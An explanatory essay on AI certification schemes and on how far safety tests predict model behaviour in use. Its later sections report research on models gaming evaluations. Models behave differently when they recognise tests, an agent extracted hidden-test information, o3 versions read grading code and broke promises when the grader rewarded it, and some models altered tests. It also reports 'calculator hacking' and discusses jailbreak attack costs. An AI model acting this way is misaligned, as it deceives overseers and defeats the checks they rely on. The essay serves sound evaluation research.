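The best-known AI certificate attests conformity to ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. A company can hold the certificate without anyone having tested its models. MLCommons points out that the standard does not specify the measurements that would show whether a model stays within acceptable risk.

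The organisation first decides which parts of its business the system covers. It then assesses the risks of its AI work, chooses measures to address them, and compares those measures with the 38 controls in the standard's annex. Its Statement of Applicability records which controls it uses and why it left out the others. Managers must review how well the system works and correct any problems.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell chatbots. Alder finds that jailbreaks succeed against its chatbot 30% of the time. Its managers record the risk, explain why they accept it, assign someone to monitor it and review the decision every quarter. The same attacks succeed against Birch's chatbot only 1% of the time, but nobody at Birch has written down who is responsible for checking. Alder could well get the certificate while Birch is refused. An auditor might challenge Alder's reasoning, but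 the standard sets no maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

Certification involves three kinds of organisation. ISO and IEC write the standard but don't certify anyone, and ISO doesn't let certified companies use its logo. A certification body, usually a commercial audit firm, examines the company's documents and then checks whether its staff follow them. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, checks the certification body. Since 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems, including knowledge of AI. Accreditation is generally voluntary, so a buyer should check whether a certificate's issuer is accredited.

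Several large developers have been certified to ISO 42001, with certificates that vary in scope. Amazon's cloud business announced one in November 2024 that covered only four named services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models from several companies. "Amazon is ISO 42001 certified" would therefore be a much broader claim than that first certificate supported. Microsoft has a certificate for its 365 Copilot assistant. Anthropic announced one for its AI management system in January 2025, issued by Schellman, an audit firm that the American accreditation body had accredited.

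Auditors compare what a company does with what the standard and the company's own policies require, and they call any breach a nonconformity. A company has to correct serious nonconformities to get or keep its certificate. The public can usually see the certificate and its scope but not the audit report, so outsiders don't know what the auditor found.

Test results could make such a certificate more informative. MLCommons suggests that companies use its jailbreak results as evidence in the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, and to justify the protections listed in their Statement of Applicability. A company with a Poor grade could still conform if it handled the result properly. (The European standard meant to support the EU's AI Act is a separate document, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace it.)

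### Agents, training data and grades that nobody asked for

AIUC-1 is a standard from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, for AI agents that businesses use, for example to answer customers. Certification combines an audit of the applicant's safeguards with technical tests of the agent. The tests are repeated at least every quarter, and the certificate lasts a year. The start-up also arranges insurance for agents, which gives it an unusual reason to be strict, since bad certificates could lead to expensive claims. This incentive applies only to harms that the insurance covers.

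Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded by the composer and former AI executive Ed Newton-Rex, certifies that a developer did not train a generative model on copyrighted work without a licence. It reviews the developer's written account of where the training data came from. The claim is narrow enough for most people to understand, but it depends heavily on the developer's honesty, because nobody can reconstruct a training set from the finished model. The certificate also doesn't cover what the model does, so a model trained entirely on licensed chemistry textbooks could qualify and still help someone make a poison.

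BSI, Britain's national standards body, also sells certification, and in October 2026 it added its own AI schemes. In other industries it certifies both products and management systems, so a buyer can't tell from BSI's name alone whether anyone has tested a model. The buyer has to check which scheme a certificate refers to and what it covers.

Guidelight publishes standards for AI developers and grades companies against them whether or not they apply. Developers can't keep a bad result off the list by declining to take part, as three did with AILuminate's French grades. But a developer that never applied has not agreed to open its records, so assessors can examine less. It has also not signed a licence, so Guidelight can lower its grade, but there is no licence for it to revoke.

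Each scheme answers the four questions differently:

| Scheme | Which version? | Which product? | Who checked? | What counts as a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Numbered benchmark version and language | One fixed chatbot configuration | MLCommons, with a secret evaluator | Advertising a changed system under the old grade, or misstating the result; a low grade is not a breach |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Dated edition of the standard | The part of the organisation named in the scope | A certification body, ideally an accredited one | Not following the standard or the company's own policies |
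| BSI's AI schemes | The scheme named on the certificate | Whatever the certificate names | BSI | Failing the requirements of that scheme |
| AIUC-1 | The edition in force at the audit | A company's AI agent | An outside auditor, plus repeated technical tests | Missing a required safeguard or failing to keep up the tests |
| Fairly Trained | Its criteria for licensed training data | The certified model | Fairly Trained, from the developer's account | Training on copyrighted work without a licence |
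| Guidelight | The standards behind the grade | The developer | Guidelight, without an application | Falling short lowers the grade; there is no licence to lose |

AILuminate's grades are the clearest about which version and product they cover, but the scheme has no pass mark, so a developer with a Poor grade has broken no rule and can advertise the grade. Fairly Trained has a definite rule, but outsiders would struggle to prove that a company had broken it. None of the schemes combines a fixed safety threshold with tests that outsiders can repeat. OpenGL offers roughly that combination for compatibility.

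In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, which is meant to write open specifications and testing criteria for AI models, systems and applications. Its members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Siemens. Certifiers could then test against the same criteria, provided the members agree on requirements precise enough that a product could fail them.

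## Which AI safety requirements can be turned into a pass-or-fail test?

A pass-or-fail test needs a way to tell a right result from a wrong one, which is called a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to 1978. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a program that identifies leap years. A tester enters 1900 and the program answers "false". The tester judges that answer by the calendar rule that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Since 1900 is not divisible by 400, the program passes, and anyone who disputes the verdict can look up the rule.

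Mughal and Bilal suggest asking, for any verdict, what one would point to in order to defend it. Their review covers language models that test software, but the question is just as useful for AI safety.

### What OpenGL has that "safe" lacks

OpenGL's tests need a tolerance because correct drivers can draw slightly different images. Fuchsia, Google's operating-system project, keeps a copy of Khronos's test code that includes several ways to compare a driver's image with a reference image. The strictest fails the driver if any pixel differs. A looser one blurs both images slightly, allows for shifts of one pixel, and calculates a difference score. According to comments in the code, a valid image usually scores under 0.01, and the recommended pass threshold is between 0.02 and 0.05.

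An engineer has to choose that threshold. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it passes is correct, and complete if it passes everything that is correct. A wider tolerance makes the oracle more complete but less sound, because it fails fewer good drivers and passes more bad ones. Still, anyone can read the threshold and see which image the test compares against.

The OpenGL specification, *OpenGL 4.6 (Compatibility Profile)* (2018), also requires a driver to produce an identical result whenever it runs the same command from the same starting state, with exceptions for some shaders that write to memory. The specification gives testability as one reason, since a failure is much easier to investigate if it can be reproduced. Chatbots usually lack this property because they choose their words partly at random, so the same chatbot may refuse a request one day and comply with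 it the next.

The requirement "the model is safe" has no reference image to compare outputs with and no tolerance for differences. If a chatbot lists household chemicals that people should never mix, one tester may see a useful warning and another a recipe, and neither can settle the disagreement by citing the standard.

Researchers often have another model decide whether a reply passes. *ASTRAL* (2025), an automated safety-testing method, has a language model label each reply safe, unsafe or unknown and give a reason. The message that sets up this judge does not define "safe", although a second prompt includes two examples. A developer that challenged a verdict would mostly be disputing what the judge had learned in training. AILuminate also uses language models as its evaluator, but a developer can compare the verdicts with a written standard. Mughal and Bilal found that just over half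 of the studies they reviewed reached verdicts without any specification.

Safety requirements can be about documents and records, an organisation's practices, a model's measured behaviour, or the absence of some property. The next four parts use invented clauses to show what an assessor could check in each case.

### Documents and records

A requirement that developers be "transparent about risks" could become: "By the day a model first becomes available to customers, the developer publishes a report that names the model version and gives the result of every test in Annex A." An assessor, or anyone else with an internet connection, could read the report, check its date against a web archive and confirm that it gives a result for every test.

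The drafters would have to decide whether a preview for fifty customers counts as "available", and what the developer may leave out. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk management standards. It found that the companies could still decide how much to disclose, and that some frameworks allowed redactions, for example to protect security or intellectual property. Without a rule on redactions, a developer could satisfy the clause with a report that was mostly blacked out.

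The clause also replaces a requirement to be transparent with a requirement to publish. A report full of alarming results would pass, as would one whose tests were too easy to reveal anything. But publication at least lets critics examine the report, and the clause is easy to check.

### Organisational practices

"The developer responds promptly to serious incidents" could become: "The named safety officer receives a written report within 24 hours of an employee logging an incident as defined in Annex B, and records a decision within 72 hours."

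An auditor would check the timestamps in the company's incident log and interview staff to see whether they know the procedure. The auditor could also file a made-up incident without warning and time the response. The public would see none of this and would have to rely on the auditor.

Some companies already have parts of such a system. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, and Microsoft's framework includes channels for reporting serious incidents. Ziosi and colleagues note that general risk-management standards such as ISO 31000 don't explicitly cover this kind of reporting. They recommend formal escalation procedures and protected channels for employees who raise concerns.

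The clause's weakness is that the 72-hour clock starts only when someone logs an incident. A developer that logs 200 incidents and escalates 198 of them on time has broken the clause twice, while one that logs none because its staff are afraid to has a perfect record. An auditor would also need to look for unlogged incidents, perhaps in customer complaints. Meeting the deadline also doesn't ensure that the decision is a good one.

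### Measured behaviour

The requirement "The model refuses harmful requests" could become a pass-or-fail test in which the assessor sends the model each of the 1,000 requests in list R, version 2, ten times, at the settings customers use. The model passes if at most 1% of the 10,000 replies give the harmful help described in the scoring guide.

Each test has to be repeated because the model's replies vary. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) distinguishes an atomic oracle, which judges a single run, from an aggregated oracle, which combines the verdicts from several runs under the same conditions. If a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, one attempt will probably miss the problem. Ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.95^10), and it takes about 60 to reach 95%.

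The method of combining the verdicts can matter even more. Suppose a model gives exactly one harmful reply in ten to every request on the list:

| Counting rule | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Count each harmful reply | 10% |
| Count a request if most of its replies are harmful | 0% |
| Count a request if any of its replies is harmful | 100% |

The same 10,000 replies could make the model look perfect or hopeless, so the counting rule has to be in the clause.

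The judge's mistakes also affect the result. If v is the true rate of harmful replies, m the share of harmful replies that the judge misses, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = v(1 − m) + (1 − v)f.

If the judge misses 10% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, a model whose true rate of harmful replies is 1% would have a measured rate of about 2.9%. Even a model that never gave a harmful reply would have a measured rate of 2% and fail the 1% limit. A pass mark therefore means little unless the scheme also measures and publishes its judge's error rates.

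Some behaviour can be checked without a judge. If a standard prohibits an AI agent from sending data to any address outside an approved list, the network log will show whether it did. Drafters should probably use clauses like this wherever they can, because they leave much less to argue about.

The evidence for a refusal rate is the model's replies and the verdict on each one. Outsiders can repeat the test if they can get both the list of requests and the model. Keeping the list secret makes the test harder to game, but then only the assessor can repeat it. The clause covers only the requests on the list. A model that refuses everything would also pass, so the clause needs a second list of harmless requests that the model must answer. The test does not show whether a good score predicts behaviour in ordinary use.

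A numerical clause can also hide a moral choice. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a selection process may be discriminatory if it picks one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most favoured group. A hiring system that selects 50 of 100 men must select at least 40 of 100 women to pass. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the system treated a particular applicant justly. One of the 50 AI standards experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK. The rule also requires a selection rate, which a chatbot may not have because it mostly produces text.

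### The absence of a property

No finite test can establish that a model has no dangerous capability, so a clause can only specify how hard assessors must look for one. For example, a clause could read: "Five assessors with the qualifications in Annex C spend a total of 400 hours trying to get the model to score above 20% on task set T, with its filters switched off. They do not succeed."

The evidence would be the assessors' logs and scores. Few people could see it, because the assessors need unusually deep access to the model and publishing the tasks might help someone misuse the model. Turning the requirement into a test also changes it from a claim about the model to a claim about what the assessors' search found. A better technique found next year might push the same model's score above 20%, so the claim needs a date.

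A single success in a test disproves the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Hidden aims are harder to test for. A model that concealed an aim its developers didn't intend, and did so well, would give the expected replies throughout the test. Barr and colleagues describe testing as doing something to a system and then observing a response that depends on what was done. A model with a hidden aim and a model without one could respond identically, and no oracle (the procedure that decides whether a response is correct) could tell them apart from those responses alone.

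A standard could instead require the model to behave well in a fixed set of staged situations where it could gain by misbehaving, or require the developer to carry out a specified investigation. Both requirements may well be worth having, but the first concerns measured behaviour and the second organisational practice, so neither would justify the words "no hidden aims" on a label.

### Setting the pass mark

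The simplest pass mark is a rate, such as the 1% limit on harmful replies. How precisely a test can measure that rate depends on the number of trials. If a model gives no harmful replies in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 trials with no harmful replies, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 harmful replies if users sent a million similar requests.

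A single failure rate also applies the same limit to every kind of failure, although 1% may be tolerable for insults and far too high for weapon-building instructions. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that developers justify their thresholds and tie them to the severity and likelihood of harm. They found that the companies often did not explain the thresholds in their frameworks.

A pass mark can also be a comparison, such as "no more harmful replies than the reference system", which is roughly how AILuminate sets most of its grades. This avoids having to defend an absolute number. But Mughal and Bilal point out that the strength of a comparison depends on how independent the reference is. Two chatbots trained on similar data may share a weakness that a comparison between them won't reveal. A developer's own previous model is a particularly weak reference, because beating it shows only that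 the developer has improved. The scheme also has to keep the reference system running, or replace it and change what a pass means.

For deliberate misuse, the pass mark can be a minimum cost to an attacker of bypassing the model's safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models by an estimate of this cost, which ranged from $58 to more than $14,000. It accompanies a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a floor based on defences that other developers already use. Meeting that standard does not certify a model as secure. A scheme can compare the cost with what a likely attacker could afford, which is hard to do with a refusal rate. But the figure depends on the testers' skill and tools, and it will fall as tools improve, so a clause would have to fix the procedure and the date. The figure also measures the cost of finding a way in for the first time,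 and if the attacker then shares the method, everyone else may pay almost nothing.

A system can meet some of these pass marks and fail others. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 0.5% of the requests on a list, half the reference system's rate, but an attacker can reliably defeat its safeguards for $40. It would meet a 1% limit and beat the reference system, but fail any serious requirement for how much an attack must cost.

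### Is it too early to write these standards?

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) favours private standards for governing AI but makes a good case against writing them too soon. Its main example is from the early internet. In the 1980s, ISO designed a set of networking rules called OSI largely in advance, with the support of many governments, and the rules were far more complicated than was practical. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a more informal group of engineers, wanted to see working implementations before it approved a rule, and its protocols prevailed over OSI.

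A committee that writes an AI safety test before anyone has shown that the test works could repeat ISO's mistake. Companies might ignore the standard or, worse, adopt it and get "only the illusion of safety or security", as Mueller and Yoo put it. They also cite NIST's warning that a standard that gets ahead of the science may be counterproductive or even "technically incoherent".

Numerical thresholds can go out of date especially quickly. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a vetoed California bill set the threshold at 10^26. Within months of the veto, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had reportedly matched leading Western models with considerably less computing power. Mueller and Yoo cite this as an argument against regulation, which is slow to amend. A private body could revise its threshold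 sooner, but the threshold could be just as wrong until then.

Mueller and Yoo acknowledge the argument that waiting for researchers to work out which methods are reliable may expose the public to avoidable harm. Participants quoted by the ITU wanted formal standards much faster, and some called for agreed "red lines" that AI systems must not cross.

Roberts and Ziosi think the formal standards bodies are too slow to write tests for the most advanced models, since an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months. They propose that those bodies concentrate on processes and well-understood problems, while faster organisations such as MLCommons and government AI safety institutes write the detailed specifications. A process standard could, for example, require a developer to test for certain risks before release and accept the current version of a named benchmark as one way to do so. If the benchmark became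 too easy, a new version could replace it without any change to the standard. Some of the experts they interviewed also preferred to certify organisations rather than models, because models change so often that a model's certificate might soon lose its value.

Process rules can come first because many of them don't depend on which test is best. Before testing begins, a developer can write down what it will do if a model exceeds a threshold, such as adding safeguards, withholding the model or stopping development. It can also explain why it chose that threshold and name the people who will decide. Ziosi and colleagues note that industries such as aviation and medical devices have long used risk-management standards of this kind. The researchers want future standards to combine those practices with the specific thresholds and triggers in AI companies' frameworks.

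The two positions are closer than they look, because Mueller and Yoo are worried about unproven standards, and naming a decision-maker in advance is hardly experimental. The process-first approach seems to put the work in the right order, but it delays the answers most buyers want. Until the tests are ready, a mark could attest only that the developer follows a sound procedure, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does. Many people who saw that mark on a chatbot's website would take it as a claim about the chatbot, so this approach can also create an illusion of safety.

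Requirements about records and practices could go into a licensed standard now. Tests of behaviour should probably wait until several independent groups have run them on the same models and reached similar verdicts. That agreement would serve the same purpose as working implementations do for internet standards. For dangerous capabilities, a conformance claim should name the assessors, their methods and the hours they spent, and state only that they did not find the capability.

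## How far do test results predict what an AI model does in use?

Suppose a chatbot answers all 24,000 of AILuminate's English prompts, from the practice and official sets combined, without breaking the rules, and the judge makes no mistakes. The chatbot may still misbehave occasionally, because 24,000 trials can easily miss a rare failure.

Let p be the chance that the chatbot fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

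(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 24,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.000125, or 1.25 failures in 10,000. If people had 100 million conversations a day with the chatbot, a failure rate at that bound would mean 12,500 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but testers would need 300 million clean trials to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

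The formula also assumes that testers drew the trials at random from real use, which they almost never do. AILuminate's prompts are requests for harmful things, while most people ask for recipes or help with homework, so 12,500 may be far too high. It may also be too low, because the prompts leave out expert attackers, long conversations and new kinds of requests that appear after the test. Statisticians call this mismatch distribution shift, and when it is large, the bound holds only for prompts like those in the test. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but testers learn less from 24 rewordings of each of 1,000 questions than from 24,000 unrelated questions.

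### Testing on real conversations

Developers can get closer to a random sample by testing on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations from users who had let OpenAI use their data, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user message. An unreleased model wrote the next reply, and an AI grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the grader checked the model's replies to actual users the same way.

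The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, so the method was good at telling common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. Predictions based on a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses for testing were right only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Those prompts also came from real conversations, but OpenAI had chosen them because earlier models handled them badly. Buyers may therefore learn little about ordinary use from a pass on a list of hard prompts.

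For GPT-5.4, the method's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The method's worst error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

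An outside certifier could run a rougher version of the test. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data. That difference is one measure of how much distribution shift reduces the forecasts' accuracy. WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, so it may work less well for other companies.

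Even a random sample of conversations is likely to miss very rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. At 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times a day. Testers therefore still need to search deliberately for the worst failures.

### Users who search for failures

Some users also look for failures deliberately. They choose prompts that are likely to make the model fail, try again when one doesn't, and tell others when one does. The average failure rate among ordinary users is a very poor guide to how often the model will fail for these users.

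Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, proposed measuring the difference with a "Resilience Gap". Testers give a chatbot the same prompts with and without publicly known attacks, then calculate

Resilience Gap = safe rate without attacks − safe rate under attack.

In October 2026, Maple and colleagues reported violating replies at average rates of 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them, a gap of about 7.6 percentage points.

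An average success rate across attacks can hide the most successful one. Suppose testers try 20 attacks, of which 19 never work and one always does. The average success rate is 5%, but anyone who knows the working attack succeeds every time. A certifier should therefore report the result for the most successful attack as well as the average.

The set of known attacks also changes over time. Goel and colleagues recommend testing again when a new class of attack appears, and they quote a statement in a draft international standard that developers cannot prevent jailbreaks entirely. Their method therefore measures how well the chatbot resists attacks known at the time of the test, but does not predict how well it will resist attacks invented later.

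### Test questions the model has met before

A score can also mislead if the test's questions were in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model has learned safe replies to 900 of a test's 1,000 requests, but gives harmful replies to 10% of new requests. It will give about 10 harmful replies on the other 100, so its measured rate will be about 1% instead of 10%. This can happen without cheating by the developer, because models are trained on vast amounts of web text, which can include published tests.

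The obvious way to stop developers from training a chatbot on test prompts is to keep the prompts secret, as with AILuminate's official set. MLCommons can also compare a chatbot's scores on the official and practice sets. A much better score on the practice set would suggest that the developer had trained the chatbot on those prompts or very similar ones.

Test items are harder to keep secret when the model is an agent that can run programs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator. The model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Højmark and colleagues also found that experimental versions of OpenAI's o3 looked for or read the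 grading program in up to a third of runs on some tests. Testers therefore have to keep the answers and the grading software out of reach of both the agent and the developer.

Keeping test questions secret prevents a model from learning those questions, but it can still learn what safety tests are generally like. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which general knowledge about evaluations raised models' refusal rates and safety scores, an effect that new questions can't remove.

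### Long conversations and agents with tools

Each test in AILuminate's first full version covers one prompt and one reply. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out hazards that emerge over a long conversation and the cumulative effects of repeated use. For agents, the difference between the risk in one action and the risk over a whole job can be very large. An agent that does something harmful in one action out of 1,000 will look quite safe in a test of single actions. Over a job with 300 actions, it has about a 26% chance of doing something harmful at least once (1 − 0.999^300), if the actions are independent. In practice they often aren't, because one mistake can lead to others.

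For ordinary chat, the remedy may be fairly simple. The conversations that Williams and colleagues replayed could already contain many turns, so the new model had to continue a realistic exchange. In early experiments, extending the exchange by several more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Agents are harder to test because their actions depend on files, websites and other software that change over time. Testers usually can't recreate these exactly, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm they want to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The imitation worked much better when the second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

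The researchers tested how realistic the result was by showing an AI judge a real continuation and a simulated one and asking which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of the extra information and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is promising evidence for coding at one company, but an outside certifier would need unusually deep access to the developer's records to do the same.

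### Changes after the test

Developers often change a product after testing it, and changes that seem minor can matter a lot. To find the cause of their forecasting errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations it had already had with users. The software around the model in the test differed from the software that served the public, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

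Rates of misbehaviour also changed while a model was in use. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's time in use than between successive models. The kinds that changed most varied more between models. The researchers could not isolate the cause of the changes during use, because OpenAI had updated its standing instructions and made other adjustments in those periods, and users' habits may have changed too. A launch-day result may therefore be out of date within months even if the model's weights stay the same.

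The best remedy is to keep measuring how models behave after release. OpenAI learned how badly it had underestimated calculator hacking only because it ran the same grader on real traffic. But its study left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, and outsiders can't see the traffic. The graders also rely partly on signs of intent in a model's written reasoning, which may be less clear in future models.

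An outsider without access to a deployed model's traffic can send it the same prompts at intervals and look for changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) presents a tool for this, but describes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, as "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". If a model can recognise the test prompts, its answers to them may stay the same while its behaviour with users changes.

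### How often models recognise a test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three main ways. They ask a model whether a conversation comes from a test, count how often it mentions a test without being asked, or look for signs in its internal activity that it recognizes a test.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate how test-like 746 transcripts were, some from tests and some from real use. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test was rated as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones. These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but it may never consider the question by itself. The scores also depend on method, since changing which AI model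 had written the replies in the real conversations noticeably changed how test-like those conversations seemed.

Williams and colleagues compared real traffic with a selection of alignment and capability tests, some public and some private. Their results for GPT-5.2 were more extreme:

| Sign of recognition | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| The model, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
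| Its reasoning mentions that someone is testing its alignment | 1.20–26.80% of alignment tests | 0.018% |
| Its reasoning considers how someone will oversee or grade it | 61.87–76.03% of alignment tests | 0.12% |

The model recognised private tests as readily as public ones, so it can't have relied only on having seen the questions before. It usually identified a test by the format of the task. Some of the 5.38% were understandable mistakes, because users sometimes try out a chatbot's abilities or ask for help with school assignments.

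How often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested varies so much between tests that no single rate describes the model. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness in research by a Singapore laboratory. Yet in one set of experiments in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), the same model treated the task as a test in its reasoning less than 5% of the time. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models.

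A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that all six open models they studied internally represented tests and real use differently. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of recognition, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which replies would contain one. Counting mentions can therefore reveal that a model recognises tests, but a low count doesn't rule it out.

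Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one of Anthropic's models because the model so often said it was being tested. A conformance scheme would also need to allow a result of "no valid result", in addition to pass and fail.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Test results predict behaviour in use less well if models act differently when they recognise a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) checked for this in the simplest way, by adding a sentence to each prompt explaining that it was part of an evaluation. Measured bias fell in almost every model tried. The paper notes that this is also mildly reassuring about its original results, because the extra sentence should have made no difference if the models had already been treating the unmarked prompts as a test.

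A model that recognises that it is being tested can also behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if it infers that nothing real is at stake. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models that had recognised a test complied 32.1 percentage points more often when their reasoning treated it as a test of skill than as a test of safety. A certifier therefore can't correct for recognition by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

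Other researchers have changed models' internal activity directly. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research discussed Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a talk published as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This suggests that the model had been behaving well partly because it recognised the tests.

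Experiments that suppress a model's recognition of a test may exaggerate how much of its good behaviour depends on that recognition. Feng and colleagues identified the 5,000 neurons, small units inside a model, whose activity differed most when the model's reasoning mentioned a test, and held them at their normal level. Mentions of testing fell from between 12.6% and 51.8% of runs to at most 1.4%. Refusals also fell in QwQ-32B, but the missing mentions accounted for only 4–10% of that drop. About half of it came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, which the intervention had also suppressed.

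There is also evidence that recognising a test sometimes has little effect on a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites a study which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model could be good at recognising tests without ever changing its behaviour in response.

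These experiments show that recognition can change behaviour, but not how large the effect is in any given model. A certifier would have to measure the effect in each model it tests, and again when the model changes.

### Training that makes models side with the grader

A model's ability to recognize a test is more worrying if the model has learned to aim for a pass. Two models might both keep their promises during a safety test, one because its developer wants honesty and the other because it expects the grader to reward honesty. They get identical scores as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, but they may behave differently when nobody is grading.

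Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second tendency reward-seeking. They measured it by changing what models believed about the grader. The models were several checkpoints, or saved versions, from a single training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and included no safety training.

The researchers trained one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the company's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. The documents never described how an AI had behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required.

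| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader's supposed wishes far more closely, even though the leadership wanted the opposite in each case. The pattern was similar in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, and in harmless choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Over the training run, models increasingly followed the grader over users, the leadership or EU law. Their choices between those other authorities changed much less, so the late version had not simply become more responsive to whatever it read.

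Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by altering the tests. The retrained gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The retrained Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

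The evidence on o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87% does not describe a released product. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, though that would not easily explain why the effect grew so much between the early and late versions.

A conformance scheme could make this problem worse. A published safety standard describes what graders reward, and it will probably end up in models' training data. A reward-seeking model might then follow the standard only when it expected a check. Højmark and colleagues did not test real standards, so this is a reasonable concern rather than a finding.

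### Making tests realistic and looking inside the model

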